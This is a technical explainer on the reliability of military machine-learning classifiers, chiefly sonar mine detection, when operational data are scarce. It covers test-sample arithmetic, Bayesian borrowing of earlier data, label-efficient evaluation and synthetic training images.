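# Keeping military AI reliable when operational data are scarce: human feedback, retraining and monitoring

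## What reliability means for military AI, and why data are scarce

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, for example to pick out vehicles in drone video or mines in sonar records. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their performance depends heavily on those examples, and armed forces often have few that resemble a real operation. Defence organisations and their contractors try to make up for this shortage after fielding a system. Users report errors, developers retrain the model on those reports, and monitoring software tracks the next version. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from the United States.

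Mine hunting is a typical case. An underwater drone carries a side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to both sides and records the echoes. An object that stands above the seabed returns a bright echo with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. Automatic target recognition software, which finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, marks the shapes that resemble mines, and a sailor checks them. Suppose developers built such a classifier from surveys of a few sandy bays, and a navy then sends it to a rocky strait where an enemy has laid a type of mine that appears in none of those surveys. No one can infer the classifier's success rate in the strait from its success rate in the bays.

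The US Navy faced a version of this problem in 2026, after Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy turned to Domino, a software company whose pitch emphasized speed. *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* (Tom's Hardware) says the software should let operators spot detection models' failures in the field and push corrections. The alternative is to send information back to a laboratory and wait for developers to train a new model.

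### How developers train and test a model

Most military classifiers are built with supervised learning. People first label a set of examples with the correct answer, such as "mine-like" or "not mine-like". The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and an image model may have hundreds of millions of them. During training, the model classifies an example, and the algorithm measures the error against the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The algorithm repeats this over the whole set many times. Whitty (2022), a Marine Corps officer, warns in *The Battle with Data* that too many similar examples can overfit a model, meaning that it fits its training set closely but misclassifies new data.

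To detect overfitting, developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. They use training data to set the model's parameters, and validation data to make choices such as when to stop training and which version to keep. Those choices also tune the model to the validation data, so a fair estimate of performance needs test data used for neither purpose. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives 10 to 30 percent as the usual share to set aside for testing. Part of that share can form an independent test set, which an outside test organisation withholds from the developers.

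An experiment at the Polish Naval Academy shows how much validation and test results can differ. Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained five detectors on sonar images from five survey missions and withheld two complete missions for testing. They cut the images into small overlapping patches and split the patches between training and validation, so near-duplicate views of one object could appear in both sets. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks real targets above false ones and locates them precisely. Faster R-CNN had the highest validation score, 0.568 for the two mine-like classes, but the lowest score on the first withheld mission, 0.064. It ranked second on the other withheld mission, where no detector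 scored above 0.084.

### Reliability and average accuracy

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions of use. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across whatever mix of conditions a test contained. Suppose a classifier is right 98 percent of the time on sand and 50 percent of the time on rock. If nine in ten test images show sand, its average accuracy is about 93 percent, a figure that would badly mislead a crew bound for a rocky strait. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) broke up such averages by sorting underwater images by measurable factors such as visibility and illumination. Detection performance varied systematically between the groups, and the sorting exposed previously hidden failures.

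Accuracy also misleads when targets are rare. The first withheld Polish mission contained 21 labelled targets in 35,672 patches. Software that marked nothing would have been right on more than 99.9 percent of the patches but would have found no mines. Testers therefore report recall, the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. At the threshold that Powarzyński and colleagues used for comparison, all five detectors found every cylindrical target in that mission. Even the detector with the fewest false target detections produced about 15 for every 100 patches without a labelled target. That is more than 5,000 over the whole mission, although the same rock can be counted several times because patches overlap.

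Purchasers sometimes state the conditions in which they expect software to work. In 2023 the US Navy invited small companies to improve its mine-recognition software, in Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. The Navy said existing software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and performed worse in cluttered coastal water. When one bidder asked whether the sensors would change, the Navy answered that they probably would, but that it did not expect an algorithm to perform on datasets outside its training. That condition is clear, but it may not hold in use, because an enemy can lay new mines in new places.

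Engineers have long measured the reliability of machinery by the mean time between failures. The Department of Defense considers that measure too narrow for learned models, because software does not wear out and a model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. The department asks test teams to define new measures and to keep the entire history of a system's performance, so that decision makers have more information than a single rate.

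### Brittleness and the performance envelope

An aircraft has a performance envelope, the range of altitude, speed and weather within which it works as specified. Its behaviour changes smoothly inside the envelope, so tests at 5,000 and 7,000 metres give a good estimate of its behaviour at 6,000. Engineers know where to expect exceptions. Physics predicts abrupt changes near the speed of sound, and human factors research has established that two-way voice communication deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

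The Department of Defense contrasts these examples with machine learning. With many common techniques, a very small change in a model's input or surroundings can sharply change its output, which engineers call brittleness. In most cases no theory predicts where these changes will occur, so failures can occur intermittently anywhere inside the apparent envelope instead of clustering at its edge. For example, a sonar classifier might identify a cylinder at 40 and 60 metres but miss it at 50.

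Brittleness undermines a standard way of testing. Testers normally choose a spread of conditions, measure performance at each, and interpolate between them. This method assumes that performance changes continuously between conditions, so it tends to overestimate how predictable a learned model is and can miss the worst cases. The guidance is to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst cases with an adversarial search, in which each result determines the next test. Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce, because no two runs at sea produce exactly the same input.

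It is less clear how often brittleness causes trouble in the field. The Pentagon's guidance describes the mechanism but gives no failure rates for fielded systems. The best-known demonstrations, some of which Whitty recounts, are deliberate attacks in which researchers made a model misclassify a stop sign by adding stickers, or a photograph by slightly altering its pixels. These experiments show that the weak points exist, but don't measure how often data from an ordinary seabed would expose one.

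A larger and better documented problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. When the shift develops over time, engineers call it drift. An input unlike anything in the training data, such as a new type of mine, is out-of-distribution. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, gives an example from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by detecting objects in drone video. A former official said that its labelled data suited deserts under clear skies and high sun, and that performance dropped over snow. The same report describes a University of Washington experiment in which a classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training photographs stood on snow and no husky did, so the model had learned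 to detect snow and would have scored very well on test photographs with the same flaw.

Sonar has the same problem, because the echo depends on the seabed, the angle and the range as well as on the object. The survey *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) lists geometric distortion, uneven backscatter and acoustic shadows among the reasons why features learned at one site transfer poorly to another. In the Polish experiment, the best score was 0.614 on one withheld mission and 0.084 on the other, with the same sonar model and the same kinds of target. The first score is uncertain because it rests on only 21 targets, and Powarzyński and colleagues could not isolate which of the many differences between the missions caused the gap. Even so, a gap that wide means one successful trial is weak evidence about the next location. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and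 Bailey, 2025) makes the same argument. A model can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-step scale of technological maturity, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data. Their example is a vision system trained mostly on desert and then used in the jungle.

### Why operational data are scarce

The obvious remedy is to train on operational data, meaning data recorded in real use or in conditions that closely match it. This is difficult for several separate reasons.

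Mines are rare, even in surveys by units that look for them. The Portuguese Navy's public collection, described in *Side-scan sonar imaging data of underwater vehicles for mine detection* (Pessanha Santos, Moura and colleagues, 2024), holds 1,170 images from 2010 to 2021. Only 304 of them contain a labelled object, according to *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of sonar classification with very little data. More than half of the mine-like contacts date from 2015 alone, so the collection may cover less variety than its eleven-year span suggests. Another public collection, KLSG, used as a benchmark in *MSF-DETR*, has 129 mine images among 1,190. By comparison, CSIS estimates that satellite image recognition needs tens of thousands of labelled images per class of object. Some data exist only in wartime, and Russian officials have described the war in Ukraine as their best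 opportunity yet to collect training data on NATO equipment.

Collecting data is also expensive because it takes specialised vehicles and trained crews. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by engineers at the sonar software firm SeeByte, reports that only a few hundred images are usually available before a mission. Where data do exist, secrecy often keeps them from the people who could use them. One senior Pentagon executive told CSIS that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements took more of their time than anything else. In its 2023 call for mine-recognition software, which fell under export controls, the Navy offered bidders only data with restricted distribution and warned that later phases might become classified.

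Adversaries can make a good dataset obsolete. Whitty recommends that US forces change the shade of paint on an aircraft or slightly vary the form of a radio signal so that an enemy's stored examples no longer match. An enemy can do the same to US forces. Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy's models had to adapt to changing enemy tactics and different seabeds.

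Operational data often lack ground truth, which is a record of what was really there, established independently of the model. A sonar image alone seldom provides it, so the Portuguese labels read "mine-like contact" and not "mine". A diver or a camera identifies the object later, if at all. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that the US military declared the transit routes through Hormuz free of mines in August 2026, after four and a half months of clearance, while Tehran claimed that it alone knew where the mines were. Without the minelayer's records, a missed mine looks the same in a database as an empty stretch of seabed.

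The last obstacle is labelling. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a face, but radar and sonar images need trained operators. De Bodinat and colleagues estimated that an experienced operator spends ten seconds on an image, or at most 35 minutes on a mission, so operators are scarcer than the time needed for labelling. Experts also disagree or give up on some images. The Polish team discarded 717 of 12,783 candidate patches as too ambiguous to label. It discarded 14.5 percent of the patches for a squat, low-profile mine shape but only 1.9 percent of those for a cylinder, so the examples that people found hardest were missing from both training and evaluation.

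More funding can pay for additional surveys and labellers, but it is less useful for obtaining archives that another agency will not release, and it cannot provide data on mines that the enemy has not yet laid.

### Too little to train on and too little to test on

A shortage of operational data affects training and testing differently, because training can also draw on data from other sources. Kwon and colleagues started with a network already trained on everyday photographs. They cut the 1,170 Portuguese images into about 153,000 unlabelled patches and, for some runs, added about 256,000 synthetic patches, which are simulated or generated examples used alongside real ones. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine how much such substitutes help.

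Real data have fewer substitutes in testing than in training. Testing how well a model handles real mines on a given seabed requires data from real mines, or close replicas, on a similar seabed, with known ground truth. Kwon and colleagues had 110 patches for testing one task and 86 for the other. On the smaller set, a single patch changes accuracy by more than one percentage point. Their model scored 0.935 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.922 for a rival trained on 1.7 billion images, but repeated runs of each model varied by about 0.02.

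A dataset can contain many labels but few distinct objects. The Polish development data contain 18,253 labels, of which 6,178 mark mine-like targets, but those 6,178 all come from repeated sonar images of three physical objects. The withheld missions tested those detectors on new surveys of the same reference objects, so they provided no evidence about a new design of mine, which was the other half of the problem in the imaginary strait. Developers also need the same scarce data for both training and testing. Once they retrain a model on a mine that it missed, they can no longer use that example as an independent test.

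### The feedback loop

The loop that defence organisations use to work around these shortages has seven steps. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Step | What happens in mine hunting | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Field | A navy sends drones out with the current classifier | Records of fielded systems; official rules and audits |
| Observe | Software and crew watch for changes in seabed, sensor and output | Statistical theory; laboratory experiments |
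| Report | A sailor records a false alarm or a missed object | Experiments with people; records of fielded systems |
| Label | An analyst decides what the object was, with ground truth where it exists | Laboratory experiments; experiments with people |
| Retrain | Developers add the new examples and adjust the model | Laboratory experiments |
| Validate | Testers check the new version on withheld data, including what the old version handled | Statistical theory; official rules and audits |
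| Redeploy | Crews receive the new version and learn how far to trust it | Experiments with people; records of fielded systems |

Public accounts of the loop focus on its speed. Officials told Bloomberg that the time to deploy an updated mine-hunting model had fallen from six months to under a week. Faster deployment helps when the seabed or the enemy changes, but it does not show that the new version finds more mines than the old one.

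The feedback loop also captures some errors more readily than others. A sailor who reviews only the contacts the software has marked will correct its false alarms but won't learn of the mines it missed. De Bodinat and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated missions by having an operator label every frame, but this required much of the labour that automatic recognition was supposed to save.

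## What a small number of tests can prove

Because sea trials are expensive, a test team may have only a few dozen results for judging a classifier. Even if every trial succeeds, the number of trials limits the reliability the team can claim.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a drone passes a replica mine in each trial, and the classifier either detects it or misses it. Let R be the classifier's reliability, here the probability that it detects the mine in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A classifier with 90 percent reliability would complete ten trials without a miss about 35 percent of the time, so ten successes do not show that a classifier is more than 90 percent reliable. The same classifier would complete 29 trials without a miss less than 5 percent of the time. A team that sees 29 successes in 29 trials can therefore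 claim at least 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a classifier below 90 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing the same test.

Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the desired confidence, and solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The team rounds the answer up to a whole number. The middle column below shows the formula's results at 95 percent confidence. The right-hand column comes from the same reasoning with one miss allowed.

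| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many misses it will allow. Suppose it plans 59 trials with no misses allowed, sees one miss, and extends the test to 93 trials with one miss allowed. A classifier with exactly 95 percent reliability would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, because it has two chances to pass.

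A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so 60 such trials support a rate below 5 percent. The rule also shows why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence.

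A reliability figure means little without its confidence level. According to a technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the same test result supports many pairs of reliability and confidence. Five successes in five trials support 55 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, or 87 percent at 50 percent confidence. Both statements are correct, so a contractor could quote the second and a sceptical buyer the first.

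In the first withheld mission of the Polish sonar experiment, every detector found all the cylindrical targets. By the same arithmetic, even if all 21 labelled targets had been cylinders, a perfect score would support a detection rate of only about 87 percent. The rate the test supports is lower still, because the sonar recorded the same few objects repeatedly.

### Results for each seabed

Suppose a navy runs 60 trials, ten on each of six seabed types, and the classifier detects every mine. At 95 percent confidence, the pooled result supports 95 percent reliability, but only for a mission with the same mix of seabeds. The ten trials on rock support only about 74 percent reliability there, because the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.74. Demonstrating 95 percent reliability on every seabed type would take 59 trials without a miss on each, or 354 in total. Testing each type at two depths and two sonar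 ranges would quadruple that number.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by assuming that performance on gravel resembles performance on rock and fitting one statistical model to all the results. This works well for most machinery, but whether a learned classifier performs similarly on both surfaces is part of what the tests are supposed to establish.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A test on replica mines measures what share of mines the classifier detects. A crew also needs to know what share of the classifier's alarms are real, which depends on how rare mines are. Suppose a survey contains one mine for every 159 other contacts, and the classifier detects 90 percent of mines and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other contacts. For every 160 contacts, it produces on average 0.9 true alarms and 1.59 false ones, so about 36 percent of its alarms are real.

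Even a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 39 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 85 percent. If the same classifier were used in a strait with one mine per 1,599 other contacts, the share would fall to about 5 percent. A trial range where a third of the objects are replica mines therefore gives a far too favourable picture of the alarms a crew will see.

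Because mines are rare, collecting test data from ordinary surveys also takes more work. If one contact in 160 is a mine, a team would have to verify the identity of about 9,440 contacts to obtain 59 mines. Using replicas avoids that work, but they have to resemble the enemy's mines.

### Borrowing from an earlier version or from simulation

Most classifiers have test records from earlier versions, and developers may also have run thousands of simulated trials. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The analyst sets a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of R before the test, and then updates it with the test results to obtain a posterior distribution. A uniform prior treats every reliability between 0 and 100 percent as equally plausible. With that prior, 20 trials without a miss give a 95 percent probability that R is above about 87 percent (the 21st root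 of 0.05).

The usual way to give old results less weight than new ones is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. As *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains, a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 pools them with the new data at full weight. The method raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the old results for each value of R, to the power of the weight. For 100 old successes the likelihood is R¹⁰⁰, and a weight of 0.3 makes it R³⁰. The old successes then count as 30 new ones and raise the lower bound to about 94 percent.

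| Weight on 100 old successes | Equivalent number of clean trials | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 60 | 95% |
| 1 | 120 | 98% |

A navy that required 95 percent would reject the new version at a weight of 0.3 and accept it at 0.4, on the same test results. Borrowing old data can also hide a new fault. If the new version misses one of its 20 mines, its lower bound falls to about 79 percent without the old data. At a weight of 0.3 the bound is 91 percent, which is higher than the bound for a perfect score without borrowing.

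The best-known way to estimate the weight from the data is to treat it as another unknown with its own prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, as the samples grow, the weight moves towards zero if old and new results conflict, and never converges to 1 even if they agree. This bias is tolerable in a safety test because it errs towards caution. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares this method with others, including one that mixes a prior built from the old data with a vague prior and uses the new results to adjust the balance between them.

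None of these methods can detect a conflict that the new data do not reveal. If retraining had reduced a classifier's reliability from 99 to 93 percent, the classifier would still have a 23 percent chance of completing 20 trials without a miss. If it did, the new record would look like the old one, and the method would keep borrowing from the old data. In simulations of 10,000 trials, *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) found that a Bayesian rule with a strongly favourable prior accepted nonexistent effects more often than a conventional test did.

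US test offices allow testers to borrow from earlier data under certain conditions. In its *Bayesian Methods* guidance, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) asks testers to weight earlier data by relevance and forbids priors so strong that the new test could barely change the result. Sieck and Kolsti (2022), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, advise teams to fix the prior before they see the data and to repeat the analysis with an uninformative one. If the two analyses lead to different decisions, the team has not collected enough data. By that standard, the 20 trials above could not support a claim of 95 percent reliability, however the earlier data were weighted.

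The best military evidence for borrowing data across tests comes from the Stryker family of armoured vehicles. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, combined data from two Stryker test phases and reported more accurate and precise reliability estimates than operational test data gave alone. According to IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates*, three National Academies studies between 1998 and 2015 had recommended combining phases, yet nearly every published analysis of a major weapon system still used only the last phase. The usual reason was that the last phase tested the most representative configuration. That reason is stronger for a learned model than for a Stryker, because retraining can change every parameter in a network, whereas a modified vehicle keeps most of its parts.

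Borrowing from simulation raises the same difficulty, because the weight given to simulated results has to reflect how closely the simulator matches conditions at sea. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose combining evidence from models and tests of differing realism throughout development, and illustrate the idea with a target detection example. They argue for a framework but do not measure how many field trials it would save.

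A more cautious approach is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst specifies only the beliefs that the evidence can justify and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the general solution for predicting whether software will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. As a simpler example, suppose an engineer can justify 75 percent confidence that a classifier misses at most 1 percent of mines, and the requirement is at most 5 percent. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 25 percent just above the 5 percent limit. The classifier then needs 45 clean trials for 95 percent confidence, instead of 59. The saving is modest, and it depends on a single belief that others can check.

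### What the formulas assume

The failure-free formula assumes that trials are independent, test conditions represent those in use, and the system does not change. All three assumptions are hard to meet in mine hunting.

Trials of a brittle model may not be independent, because its failures can be concentrated in scattered pockets of conditions. Successive images along a drone's track resemble one another, so the classifier tends to succeed repeatedly until the drone enters a pocket, then fail repeatedly. Sixty trials in six sorties may therefore contain little more information than six independent trials. If outcomes within a sortie of ten trials have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics makes the sixty trials worth about eleven independent ones, and the reliability they support falls from 95 to roughly 76 percent.

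Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analysed an assessor who is 75 percent confident that software meets its design goal but allows for some chance that successive test outcomes are correlated. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls, because a very long run without failures becomes easier to explain by a flaw in the test, such as cases that were all easy or a scoring method that overlooked failures. In some scenarios, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the test can detect failures. The exception is software simple enough to be free of faults, which no one expects of an image classifier.

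The formula applies to the mix of mines and seabeds in the test, but an adaptive enemy will choose mines outside that mix if it can, so the test conditions may not be representative. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, says deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. More trials with the same mines reduce uncertainty only about those mines.

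Retraining breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Salako and Zhao describe a strict practice for nuclear protection software, in which engineers correct any failure and restart testing with a new series of demands. A navy that applied this practice to its mine-hunting models would need 59 new trials without a failure for every update, even if it issued updates weekly. It could reuse some earlier evidence if it showed that the new version was no worse than the old one, for instance by running both on the same examples.

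### Average performance and worst cases

Designed experiments fit a curve or surface to results from a few chosen conditions, which is efficient when performance changes smoothly. Suppose testers vary a mine's burial depth, its tilt and its distance from the nearest rock, with five settings of each, for 125 trials. Suppose the classifier fails only in one small pocket, which spans a fifth of the gap between neighbouring settings of each factor. The chance that at least one of the 125 test points falls inside the pocket is one fifth cubed, or 0.8 percent. The testers would almost certainly record 125 successes, and any surface fitted to them would predict success everywhere.

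Random trials would probably miss the pocket too. It occupies only one part in 8,000 of the tested range, so 125 random trials would have about a 1.6 percent chance of hitting it. Missing it would barely distort the estimated average, because the pocket is so small. The failure-free formula still holds for a brittle system if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions of use. But a good average does not show that such a system will perform well at a given point, and an enemy who controls all three factors could put every mine in the pocket.

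Adversarial search looks for such points. The tester starts from a case that the classifier got right but was unsure about, changes the conditions slightly, keeps the change that most lowers the classifier's confidence, and repeats. This can find a pocket of failures that a grid would miss, and each failure is a specific case that the tester can give to the developers. The search takes many steps, so testers need a simulator. The Department of Defense notes that the existing automated tools all assume an accredited simulated test environment. A failure found in simulation may come from a flaw in the simulated sonar, and only a trial at sea can show whether it does.

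A search for failures also does not measure how often the classifier fails. Finding 12 failures in 50 attempts does not mean it fails 24 percent of the time, because the search focused on inputs likely to cause failures. Finding none shows only that this search did not succeed, and it does not support any confidence level. For some trained models, a mathematical proof can give a firmer answer by bounding the worst error within a defined range of inputs.

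### Estimating accuracy with few labels

Researchers have recently tried many ways to get more from each expert label. In prediction-powered inference, experts judge a small sample, an automatic grader judges a much larger one, and the experts' judgments are used to correct the grader's bias. Suppose the grader is a large image model that checks a classifier's answers on 10,000 contacts and marks 92 percent of them correct. On another 100 contacts, the model marks 93 answers correct, but experts find that only 88 are. The model overstates the classifier's accuracy by five percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 87 percent.

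*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which g is the grader's score, Z the expert's score and λ a number that sets how much the grader counts:

estimate = λ × (average g on unlabelled cases) + average of (Z − λg) on labelled cases

When λ is zero, the formula leaves out the grader's scores and averages the expert labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased, because the grader's average error appears in both terms and cancels out. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise.

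The number of expert labels saved depends on the correlation between the grader and the experts. With a very large unlabelled sample and the best choice of λ, the variance is multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the expert labels, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software that calculates how many expert labels a study will need before it begins. If the grader is useless, the paper's formulas reduce to the classical ones.

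With very few labels, even this gain can disappear, because the team has to estimate λ from those same labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data with n labels, the tuned method improves on expert labels alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). A competent grader should exceed this threshold, which is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100.

Rare failures are a more serious problem. If experts check 20 contacts and agree with the grader on every one, the estimated variance of the correction is zero, so a standard interval would be calculated as if the grader were perfect. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, warns that the usual normal approximation deteriorates in small samples and offers the bootstrap, which resamples the labelled cases. But resampling 20 agreements produces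 only agreements, so the estimated variance remains zero. The paper also notes that an interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, as with the failure-free test.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence intervals that remain valid in small samples. The researchers paired each real trial of a robot arm with a simulated trial of the same scene, then used the differences to correct the results of a larger set of simulations. This reduced the number of hardware trials they needed by 20 to 25 percent, but when the simulator differed too much from reality, the method was no better than using real trials alone. A 25 percent reduction would bring 59 sea trials down to about 44, if a sonar simulator could predict real outcomes as well as theirs did. This work includes no comparable result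 for sonar.

Other methods choose which cases to test. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), by Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, who work mainly at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government, describes a method that sends each case to the automatic graders that justify their cost and concentrates expert labels where those graders are least certain. Its confidence intervals are valid for large samples, so they are less useful to a team with 20 mines. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height and object position to try on a real robot, with a limit of 100 trials.

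Most of these methods estimate an average over all conditions, so they do not solve the problem of the rocky strait. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) instead estimates performance under particular conditions. In its simulations, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time and were 13.7 percent narrower than intervals from expert labels alone. Intervals designed for the whole population contained the true value for particular conditions less often than intended.

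The correction also requires experts to label a random sample, or one in which every case had a known chance of selection. Error reports from sailors seldom meet this condition, because sailors mostly check what the classifier has marked.

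## Experiments on training with few real examples

Developers who have only a few real images of a target can add other data, such as everyday photographs, simulated scenes or unlabelled sonar recordings. Researchers have tested these methods on military vehicles, landmines and mine-like objects. The gains are often large but depend heavily on how closely the test images resemble the training images.

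### How developers extend a small dataset

In the most common method, pretraining, developers start with a network already trained on a large, unrelated collection, usually ImageNet, which holds more than a million labelled photographs. This network can detect edges, corners and textures, which also occur in sonar images. The developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their few military examples.

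Augmentation makes altered copies of existing images by flipping, rotating or zooming them, or by adding noise. An image of a mine still shows a mine after a small rotation, so its label stays valid. The alterations have to suit the sensor, because a hue change that is harmless in a photograph may mean nothing in a sonar record.

In 3D simulation, an engineer builds a digital model of the target and places it in a virtual scene. Software then renders the scene from many angles and distances. Because the target's position in the scene is known, the software can label every image automatically and exactly.

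Image generators need less engineering. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave an image that matches a text description. Public generators were trained on few pictures of any particular armoured vehicle, so developers fine-tune them on whatever photographs they have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical with a handful of images, because it leaves the generator's parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

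Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled recordings. The algorithm makes several altered views of each patch of seabed and trains the network to produce similar internal descriptions of them. The network could do this by describing every patch identically, so the algorithm also has to keep the descriptions of different patches distinct. Developers then fine-tune the network on the few labelled patches.

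### Mean average precision

Most of these experiments report mean average precision (mAP), the measure used in the Polish sonar experiment, but here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 50 percent.

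They then rank all the detections of one class by confidence and work down the list. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of the precision at each correct detection, with a zero for every target the detector misses. Suppose a test contains four mines, and the ranked detections are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 100 percent at the first two mines and 75 percent at the third, and the missed mine counts as zero, so average precision is about 69 percent. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all classes.

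The mAP score summarises performance across all detections, ranked by confidence, whereas a crew uses the detector at one confidence threshold. An mAP of 83 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 83 percent of targets.

### Eight photographs of each vehicle

The clearest military experiment with very few images comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. For *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) collected 959 web photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They trained a detector on either 8 or 24 photographs of each type and tested it on 449 others. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

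The team fine-tuned a separate image generator for each vehicle type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs, and produced 150 new images per type. The generators often produced frontal or slightly angled views even when the instructions specified another viewpoint. The team therefore rendered 3D models of the vehicles, extracted their outlines and used them to control the generated images. The outline fixed the vehicle's shape and pose, and the generator added the paint, dust, weather and background. The team also used the 3D renderings directly as training images.

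| Training images | mAP with 8 real images per type | mAP with 24 real images per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real + generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real + edge-guided generated | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real + 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real + 3D simulation + edge-guided generated | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The detector scored only 26.6 when trained on simulated images alone. Adding eight real photographs per type and the edge-guided images raised its score to 82.7, almost the same as with 24 real photographs per type alone. The synthetic images therefore had about the same effect as 16 more photographs per type, or 240 in all. With eight photographs per type, the synthetic data added 19.8 points, of which ordinary 3D simulation contributed 14.9 before the team added any generated images. With 24 photographs per type, the synthetic data added 6.2 points.

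The detector needed somewhat more than eight photographs per type. The team used another ten of each type to decide which version to keep, and developers facing a real shortage might not have those. The detector also started from a network pretrained on a very large image collection.

The test photographs were mostly close-ups, in which a vehicle is easy to find. When the researchers required a much tighter fit between predicted and labelled boxes, scores fell by only 2.4 to 6.6 points, so the experiment mainly tested whether the detector could tell one vehicle from another. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that the generator's tendency to produce frontal close-ups happened to suit these photographs. A mine-hunting classifier has to pick out a small object against a cluttered seabed, and the TNO result provides little evidence of how much synthetic data would help with that.

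### The synthetic-to-real gap

A model trained on synthetic images usually performs worse on real ones, a loss called the synthetic-to-real gap. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to differences in object appearance, sensor characteristics, background and scene composition, and treat it as one form of distribution shift.

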